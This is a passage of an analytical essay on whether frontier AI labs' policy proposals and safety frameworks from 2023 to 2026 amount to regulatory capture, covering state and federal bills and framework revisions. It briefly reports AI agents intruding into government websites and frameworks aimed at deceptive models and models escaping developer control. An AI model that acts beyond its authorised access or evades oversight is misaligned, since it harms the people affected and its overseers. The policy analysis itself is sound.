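Some people who co-wrote the 2023 papers disagreed with the companies about SB 1047. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the May paper while working at OpenAI and left the company in 2024. That August, he and another former employee publicly criticised OpenAI's opposition to the bill. Yoshua Bengio, who had never worked at a lab, supported it. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. OpenAI's position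 in 2024 is therefore poor evidence of what its employees wanted when they co-wrote the proposals a year earlier.

### OpenAI drops licensing

In March 2025 OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy. It suggested that companies work voluntarily with a federal body in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Google also asked the federal government to preempt state laws. In May Altman told the Senate's commerce committee that having to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had proposed an agency that could grant and revoke such approval.

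By 2025 the models were much more capable, so by Altman's original reasoning the case for a licence should have grown stronger. But a new administration disliked AI regulation, and the hearing was about competition with China. OpenAI's offer closely matches the corrosive prediction, since it would have replaced binding state rules with a voluntary arrangement. A company seeking a licensed oligopoly would do nearly the opposite.

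Anthropic, by contrast, opposed preemption. In June 2025 Amodei wrote a newspaper article against a Senate proposal to freeze state AI regulation for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he called for a national transparency standard. The Senate defeated the freeze in July (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but in November congressional Republicans tried to insert preemption into the annual defence bill (Bullock, *AI Federalism*, 2025).

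California then passed a milder successor to SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to get approval for a model. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025 and added that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology develops. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August suggesting that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. This might have avoided duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let companies satisfy a binding state law through voluntary agreements.

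In his December 2026 post, Amodei said that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft of SB 53 and that the bill's author had to compromise to get at least one other large AI company to stay neutral. If he's right, at least one large company weakened the bill without having to defeat it. But his account is self-serving, and he didn't name the company.

New York's RAISE Act originally required safety plans and incident reports and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its only author on the May 2023 paper, complained that it was too broad and could endanger smaller companies. One of the sponsors replied that it didn't apply to small companies. Anthropic had no official position at that point. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December after bringing it closer to SB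 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. Clark's concern for small firms is the opposite of what the entry-barrier account predicts, but a large company that wants a milder rule could also find it a convenient argument.

### Political spending

Political spending followed the same split. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Marc Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up separate committees with tens of millions of dollars.

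In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei wrote in December that Anthropic had funded opposition to Leading the Future and fought several attempts at preemption.

Brockman and Andreessen's firm spent money in support of less regulation, which is evidence against a common plan by the labs and their investors to shut out start-ups with strict rules. It is also good evidence that people with large stakes in AI wanted weak rules. However, Brockman's donations were personal, and a company can publicly disagree with its president. Anthropic's money could in principle have supported entry barriers, but that depends on whether the rules it backed would have applied to smaller rivals.

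In August 2026 David Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). In a post from that month in the archive of The Code, a writer who appears to be Amodei argues that Anthropic's proposals help challengers. SB 53 fully covers only developers with large revenues. The writer adds that Anthropic had objected to the lower cut-off in SB 1047, and had asked the federal government to test frontier models more rigorously than models behind the frontier.

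These claims about exemptions can be checked, and under the entry-barrier account a lab would not ask for a higher cut-off. The defence is less convincing for challengers just above the cut-off, because they are not exempt.

### The FRONTIER Act and the Massachusetts bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The 269-page draft also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for companies that volunteer.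 The draft would have given it a basis in law and $100 million a year, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* explains.

The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which builds on that draft, in July. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk and set standards for who may evaluate them. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

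Anthropic had published its own framework in June. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would require developers to test their models and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, with penalties linked to their worldwide revenue. Anthropic also said Congress should not preempt state law without a federal law "at least as strong" as its framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic was asking for more than SB 53 required, and Amodei says nobody was pressing it to do so at the time.

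By the autumn every large developer had a published position. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared them:

| Company | Power to stop a release | Outside audits | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency that can test models and block a release | Yes, with detailed rules on independence | Displace them only with a federal law that matches its proposal |
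| OpenAI | CAISI as the main testing body; no position on whether it could halt a release | Yes, in every state law | A bridge to a national standard |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Yearly, at first on whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position |
| Meta | Rejects review before release; offers partly trained models to the government | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

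Google's plan best matches corrosive capture. A company would write its own process, an auditor would check that the company followed it, and the company would then certify itself. The plan would still give the government more information than it had in 2023, and public supervision could make the plan stricter in practice. But the FRONTIER Act's standards for evaluators go further than anything in Google's plan as Pielemeier and colleagues describe it.

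The Massachusetts senate was considering a bill that would require big developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and safety groups supported the bill in early September, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with its call for independent audits in every state law, unless it objected mainly to details such as how often the assessments were required.

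Anthropic's support does not fit the corrosive account. It also does not fit the usual entry-barrier story, because the duty applied to big developers. Perhaps Anthropic could comply more cheaply than OpenAI and Google and would gain from a rule that cost them more, but this is a guess without figures for each company's costs.

### Pacing, the antitrust suit and the White House lunch

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for slowing the development of the most capable models. He was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic's proposals included an international standards body that could slow or pause releases, and a treaty resembling Cold War arms-limitation agreements.

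The August post in The Code's archive says that Anthropic's preferred version of a binding slowdown would slow only the best models and would not restrict developers who are catching up. That would shrink Anthropic's lead, hurting its business and helping its challengers, so it fits neither form of capture. A slowdown for everyone would instead protect whoever was ahead when it started.

Under competition law, companies that agree among themselves to develop products more slowly can look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government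 for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The alleged agreement differs from both forms of capture because a cartel doesn't need a captured regulator. Similar public statements by several chief executives are also weak evidence of an agreement.

On 29 September some 20 executives and investors had lunch at the White House and signed a commitment they called "morally binding". *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) sets out its terms. The commitment encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said was each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. Amodei, Brockman and Google's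 Sundar Pichai attended.

The timing made the commitment look worse. In the weeks before the lunch, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had got into Australian and American government websites. Görgen reports that OpenAI knew about the Australian case in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September. A commitment with no regulator and no penalties is close to what the corrosive account predicts. But President Trump also wanted self-policing, so the companies did not have to persuade a reluctant government.

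According to Görgen, representatives of the three frontier labs had also been meeting since July to set up their own standards organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would define how companies report incidents, among other things. If a government later adopted those definitions, the organisation would be a more direct route to information capture than the 2023 papers, which at least had outside authors.

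### Anthropic's draft bill

Amodei had dinner alone with Trump two days before the lunch. The next day he brought John Thune, the Senate majority leader, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. The draft that Politico published on 16 October was last edited on 29 September, the day after he met Thune. The dates do not show that Thune saw the same text.

*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page draft. The findings section was empty, the penalties were blank, and the title was undecided, with the "AEGIS Act" among the options. The draft does not name Anthropic, but a company spokesperson confirmed it. The bill would have the Commerce Department regulate models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a lower threshold than California's, and it includes a revenue test of $500 million. The biggest developers would have to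 publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days.

The evaluators would register with Commerce. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a lab could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours. But Hashim points out that the draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves.

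To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. If Commerce won, the first suspension would last 45 days.

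Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. The possible harm far exceeds the threshold, but the lab's lawyers could argue that it isn't imminent. Commerce would have to answer that argument largely with evidence from an evaluator the lab had hired, and the model would remain available in the meantime.

The draft would also displace state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, but not laws on subjects such as child safety and consumer protection. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act displaces much the same state laws. But Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing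 law. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthropic's own earlier positions make an even more awkward comparison:

| Issue | What Anthropic had supported | What its draft contained |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified and independent, with random assignment to labs | Registered evaluators who certify themselves |
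| Frequency of evaluation | Every four months, in Massachusetts | Every 180 days |
| Stopping a model | An agency with explicit power to block a release | A court order that Commerce has to win |
| Updating the rules | Regulators able to revise them, in its SB 53 endorsement | No power for Commerce to set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| State laws | Displaced only by a federal law as strong as its framework | Displaced on disclosure, incident reports and evaluation |

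When strict state laws were on the way, Anthropic privately offered Congress a milder federal law that would have displaced them. This is the clearest case of the corrosive pattern in the company's record. The proposal does not look much like an entry barrier, since evaluators competing on price would keep costs low for everyone. Its lower compute threshold might cover more developers, but the revenue test would probably spare most small ones from the heaviest duties.

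A third possible motive is protection from arbitrary government rather than from safety rules as such. Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model that in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. LawAI, a legal research institute, called this a de facto licensing regime. Anthropic then had good reason to want a judge between itself and the department, though a law drafted for that purpose could still be weak.

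Some of the criticism came from organisations where former OpenAI staff who co-wrote the July 2023 paper had gone to work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which Cullen O'Keefe joined after OpenAI, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Nat Purser of AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, said a law that displaced state rules should at least create federal ones that could evolve. Neither was speaking for O'Keefe or Brundage, but a lab's position in 2026 is not necessarily that of the people who wrote the 2023 papers.

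### The company's defence

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics point by point, and Mowshowitz quotes him at length. Cimino said the draft omitted some measures the company wanted, including those on pacing, because they were too new to put into legal language. The risk thresholds came from California law, and he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to revise the preemption wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

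Cimino continued to defend the court process, arguing that halting a model is a substantial power and that a court can act quickly in an emergency, as it can over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that an AI catastrophe might be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. He added that even in workplace safety, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the company. This is a strong reply because, on Cimino's own comparison, the draft proposed less than workplace safety law already allows.

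Amodei went further than Cimino in admitting mistakes. In the December post, he wrote that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill, that the preemption language was too broad, and that he was ultimately responsible for both errors. He said he had not read the draft, because it was only a quick attempt to put the June framework into legal language. If Anthropic had seriously been trying to pass it, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, as he had with SB 1047.

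That is hard to reconcile with what the company said at the time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei also insisted in December that Anthropic had always advocated exactly what its public framework said. But the draft was weaker than the public version on at least evaluators and preemption. Carelessness could explain this as well as strategy could, and a draft that Anthropic's chief executive hadn't read is poor evidence of a deliberate plan, but Congress could have passed the weaker text either way.

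His best argument is that an agency that can block any model for any reason never has to explain itself and may become lax, whereas one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. He is probably partly right, but the FDA's drug reviewers have wide power to refuse a product and are still strict, partly because the burden of proof is on the company. A law could require a regulator to give reasons and let courts review them while leaving the burden of proof on the lab, but Anthropic's draft put it on the government.

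Congress may soon provide a better test. A Senate bill from Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar was close until disagreements with Anthropic delayed it, according to a headline in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which doesn't indicate whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

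*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the five principles for legislation Amodei published on 30 November were received coldly outside Anthropic. In the December post he committed the company to supporting internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and limits on releasing models that fail on safety. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. A lab that wanted weak rules would have trouble supporting a bill with all these provisions.

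## The proposals compared with the frameworks the labs adopted

Labs can adopt safety frameworks without legislation, so the frameworks show which of the 2023 measures the companies accepted voluntarily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after the July paper. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

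Google DeepMind had ten authors on the May paper but was the last of the three labs to publish a framework, while Anthropic had one author and was the first. It is also hard to say that the papers led to the frameworks, because the two partly share a source. Anthropic (2023) designed its policy in the spirit of a framework that ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, was developing with Paul Christiano, who had co-written the May paper.

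### Anthropic's policy, measure by measure

The ninth version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The table compares the first and ninth versions with the measures in the 2023 papers. "Binding" means that Anthropic's promise did not depend on what other companies do. Nobody outside the company could enforce such a promise, and the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic set up to oversee its public mission.

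| Measure in the 2023 papers | Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training | Binding, but only as an internal forecast | Absent as a separate step |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Binding: after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Binding: results in a report every three to six months |
| Controllability tests | Sketched for later models | Binding: tests of behaviour for every model a report covers |
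| Outside scrutiny before release | Expert testing of more dangerous models; audits only sketched | Conditional, and may come after release |
| Release only if safeguards match the risk | Binding | Conditional on competitors |
| Repeated assessment after release | Binding: every three months | Binding: every three to six months |
| No large jumps in capability | Partly, through frequent tests and a safety margin | Dropped |
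| Reporting to a regulator | Absent; some results published | Absent; regular public reports |
| Approval by an auditor or regulator | Absent | Absent for Anthropic alone; recommended for the whole industry |

Effective compute is roughly the computing a model would have taken to train if methods had never improved, so it rises with better methods as well as with bigger budgets. In 2023 Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just short of the warning level at one test would, after a fourfold rise, have passed that level by the next test but still be about a third below the dangerous one. Training should therefore never reach the dangerous level between tests. This is the closest Anthropic came to the July paper's suggestion that developers avoid large jumps in capability between model generations,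 though it limited only untested jumps.

The three-month interval matched the July paper's figure for repeating assessments after release. In October 2024 Anthropic moved to six months and stopped requiring the sixfold margin. It said that the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and that the science was not mature enough to determine how big the margin should be. Both reasons are plausible, and rushed quarterly tests might well be worse than careful ones every six months. The fourfold trigger was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), but was left out when the company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

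Other changes brought Anthropic's policy closer to what Anderljung and colleagues had asked for. The 2023 version dealt mainly with what a model could do, and addressed whether it would behave as intended only in a sketch of future safety levels. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports now have to include tests of both.

The match is less clear on outside scrutiny. The May paper proposed independent audits before release. Anthropic now has to get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model above a very high capability threshold and the company has cut so much from the public version that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. The trustees can request a review in other cases. Reviewers see a nearly complete text and have 30 days to comment in public, including on Anthropic's conduct. But the reports follow a fixed schedule that isn't tied to model releases, so the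 procedure doesn't require Anthropic to wait for a review before releasing a model.

### The promise to stop

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that sufficiently concerning test results should lead a developer to delay or pause training, and the July paper's highest risk level meant no release. Of all the measures, pausing training or withholding a model costs a company the most when it applies. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

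The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at level 2. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the requirements of their level. If a test during training gave a warning, the company would respond in these steps:

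- If Anthropic already had the security measures for the next level, it would activate them and continue training.
- If it did not, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and executives would decide whether to delete them.

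Anthropic said in a footnote to its policy that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not count what other companies' language models could already do when judging how much risk its own model added. The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

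Anthropic kept the commitment through the revisions of 2024 and 2025 but weakened some of the provisions around it. The first version required Anthropic to define level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. Anthropic dropped that rule in March 2025 and instead promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. That month's policy still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But if a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which gives it more latitude than a commitment to pause would.

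The February 2026 rewrite changed the commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include making strong arguments that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that accompany a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, defined as a doubling of its pace. If developers normally gain a factor of three a year from more computing and another factor of three from better methods, they progress by a factor of nine a year, and doubling that pace means a factor of 81. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that overall progress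 has to speed up. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace.

The effect of the change depends on who else is close to building such a model:

| Situation | 2023 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong case for safety, or until Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
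| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic matches those competitors |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | Pause until the safeguards are ready | No promise to delay |

The last row probably describes the most likely situation. Several companies build models of similar strength, and one with weak safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. Under another clause, if a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

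Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do research on the best models. This could well be true. An unconditional promise that a company would abandon under pressure is also weaker than it looks, and admitting this beforehand has some value. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it rejected a version of it in a footnote. The company now says that its commitments about competitors may help avoid a "race to the bottom", the phrase it used in 2023 to explain why other companies' models should not count. By its own account, the situation it fears had not arisen when it changed the policy.

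The new policy does make it somewhat harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trustees have to approve. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

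After readers asked about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The current text says that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. These statements add little to the policy, since a company is always free to pause and neither statement commits Anthropic to pausing when it would rather not.

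*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for accelerating AI research, "based on what we expect from future models". According to a technical report dated one day earlier, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. The appendix also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it may already apply, but whether it requires a delay would depend on the competitors.

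On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company can evidently still hold back a product when no outside rule requires it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) described the company's latest measures as voluntary and unilateral, and argued for slowing down. But he also called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", and said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023 the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

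### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework (OpenAI 2023) set out how the company would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. Its limits were simpler than Anthropic's levels. OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in several categories. It would not release a model that scored above medium, or continue developing one that scored above high. Both limits applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could still pass if its safeguards were good enough.

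The second version, from April 2025, has two capability thresholds. All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes OpenAI's explanation that models with "high" capability need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm before deployment". Models with "critical" capability also need such safeguards during development. Fortune (2025) presented this as a relaxation, because OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models. That is only partly fair, since the old score already accounted for safeguards. But OpenAI did replace a fixed ceiling with the word "sufficiently", and the company decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objects that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards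 worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI added a clause about rivals in the same revision. Fortune reported that the company would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if another lab had already released a similar one. Before loosening its requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

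The 2025 revision also removed persuasion and manipulation, which Shevlane and colleagues, including OpenAI employees, had listed in the May paper among the dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. According to Fortune, OpenAI would now handle those risks through its terms of service, for instance by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns, and by monitoring for violations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities.

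In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. It calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach, and its contents list includes headings on harmful manipulation, loss of control and the external reporting of safety incidents. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its voluntary framework, then included it in this document, which it wrote with legal requirements in mind. This is only one example, but it suggests that a law can bring back subjects that a company drops from a voluntary framework.

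Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The first version (Google DeepMind, 2024) applied them to autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The second (Google DeepMind, 2025) required tests of how close a model was to each level and addressed models that might deceive their developers. Version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026) is dated 17 April. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found it better overall and praised its stricter security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but called its new governance section thin.

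In the 2025 version, Google DeepMind also described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It argued, as Anthropic did a year later, that safeguards at one company do little for society if other companies have none.

| Measure | OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 to April 2026 |
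|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Kept, but persuasion dropped | Kept, with attention to deceptive models added in 2025 |
| Release only if safeguards match the risk | Kept in a new form, with an exception for rivals | Kept, with stricter security in 2026; adoption possibly dependent on others in 2025 |
| Outside scrutiny | Conditional | Conditional |
| Approval by an auditor or regulator | Absent | Absent |

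By early 2026 all three labs had therefore written something about competitors into a framework. OpenAI's normal requirement applies until a rival releases a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay applies only once the company has good evidence about its rivals, so it can go ahead when it is unsure. OpenAI's version is probably the safer of the two when labs know little about each other. But a single careless release, perhaps by a company that never had a framework, could give OpenAI a reason to lower its requirements, and that could affect whether Anthropic's promise applied.

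### Who decides

Under all three frameworks, each company decides whether it may release its own model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about a risk assessment and the plans that depend on it. The board and the trustees normally hear about the decision afterwards, and have to approve it beforehand only when the comparison with rivals plays a major role. At OpenAI, management decides on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board can overrule it. According to the commentary on version 3.1, Google DeepMind's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

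In the frameworks the labs adopted, outsiders mostly advise. Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or appropriate". METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three companies said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. This is much weaker than what Shevlane and colleagues suggested, which was that an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky training run. The same paper suggested that a developer could set up an evaluation team that is independent of the people building the models and reports directly to the company's leaders. This is much easier for a company to accept, because its leaders still make the decision.

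In its section on the whole industry, Anthropic writes that the best long-run arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. They would decide which companies have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic adds in a footnote that this should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The arrangement is close to the outside approval proposed in the 2023 papers, but Anthropic's own draft bill of October 2026 did not give an evaluator or an agency that power.

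### Where Anthropic went further than the papers

Several of Anthropic's promises went beyond what was proposed in the May paper, which one of its employees co-wrote, or in the July paper. In 2023 Anthropic promised to budget for a possible pause and to keep supplying existing customers with older models during it. It required companies that distribute its models to follow the same or similar safety measures. For level 3 models, it promised to keep records of all internal use for at least 30 days and to monitor those records for signs of harmful use or of a model trying to act on its own.

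Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that governments protect people who report safety problems. Anthropic's current policy adds protection for employees: the company promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns, and it accepts anonymous reports of violations. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to receive it, and the company attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Two hundred readers are still a real check on a misleading report, because any of them could notice that the public version leaves out something important.

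About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its procedures. The review does not cover whether the company's decisions were good.

### Two readings of the pattern

On one reading, the labs practised what they had urged on governments. Within about a year of the May paper, all three had adopted dangerous-capability tests and some rule linking the results to safeguards, before any law required it. Anthropic expected its level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". A company that wanted only the appearance of safety would have had little reason to promise a pause or to plan its finances for one. The frameworks also imposed no costs on smaller competitors, so they do not support the entry-barrier account of the 2023 proposals.

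The other reading is that the labs kept the measures that left them in control. The table for Anthropic partly supports this. Over three years of revisions, Anthropic kept its commitments to test and publish, never added one to seek outside approval, and made its promise to stop conditional.

Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. A company cannot license itself, and in 2023 there was no regulator to report to, so these measures had to remain advice to governments. But a lab could sign a contract that let an independent auditor block a release, or promise to wait for an outside review before every major launch. None of the three frameworks contains a veto of that kind. A lab that bound itself when its rivals did not might lose customers. This is a real obstacle, but it did not stop Anthropic from making an unconditional promise in 2023.

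Anthropic later lengthened its test intervals because of what it had learned about testing, and an independent regulator might have done the same. But the reason it gave for changing its commitment to pause was competitive rather than technical. This fits the second reading better, although it also supports the July paper's claim that self-regulation would not be enough. If companies relax their promises when rivals make none, a rule that covers every frontier lab could prevent this in a way that a voluntary framework cannot.

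A weaker company policy is not in itself regulatory capture, since no official has acted. It could lead to capture if governments used the frameworks as their starting point, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that frameworks of this kind have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A legislature that copied Anthropic's 2023 text would adopt a duty for companies to stop when safeguards are not ready, along with a company's own definition of "ready". If it copied the 2026 text, it would get better reports and outside reviews, but a company's duty to stop would depend on what the other companies were doing.

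## Whether the labs kept to their frameworks

A safety framework burdens a company most when one of its models crosses a threshold. OpenAI's strictest rules did not apply to any model until August 2026, when the company concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

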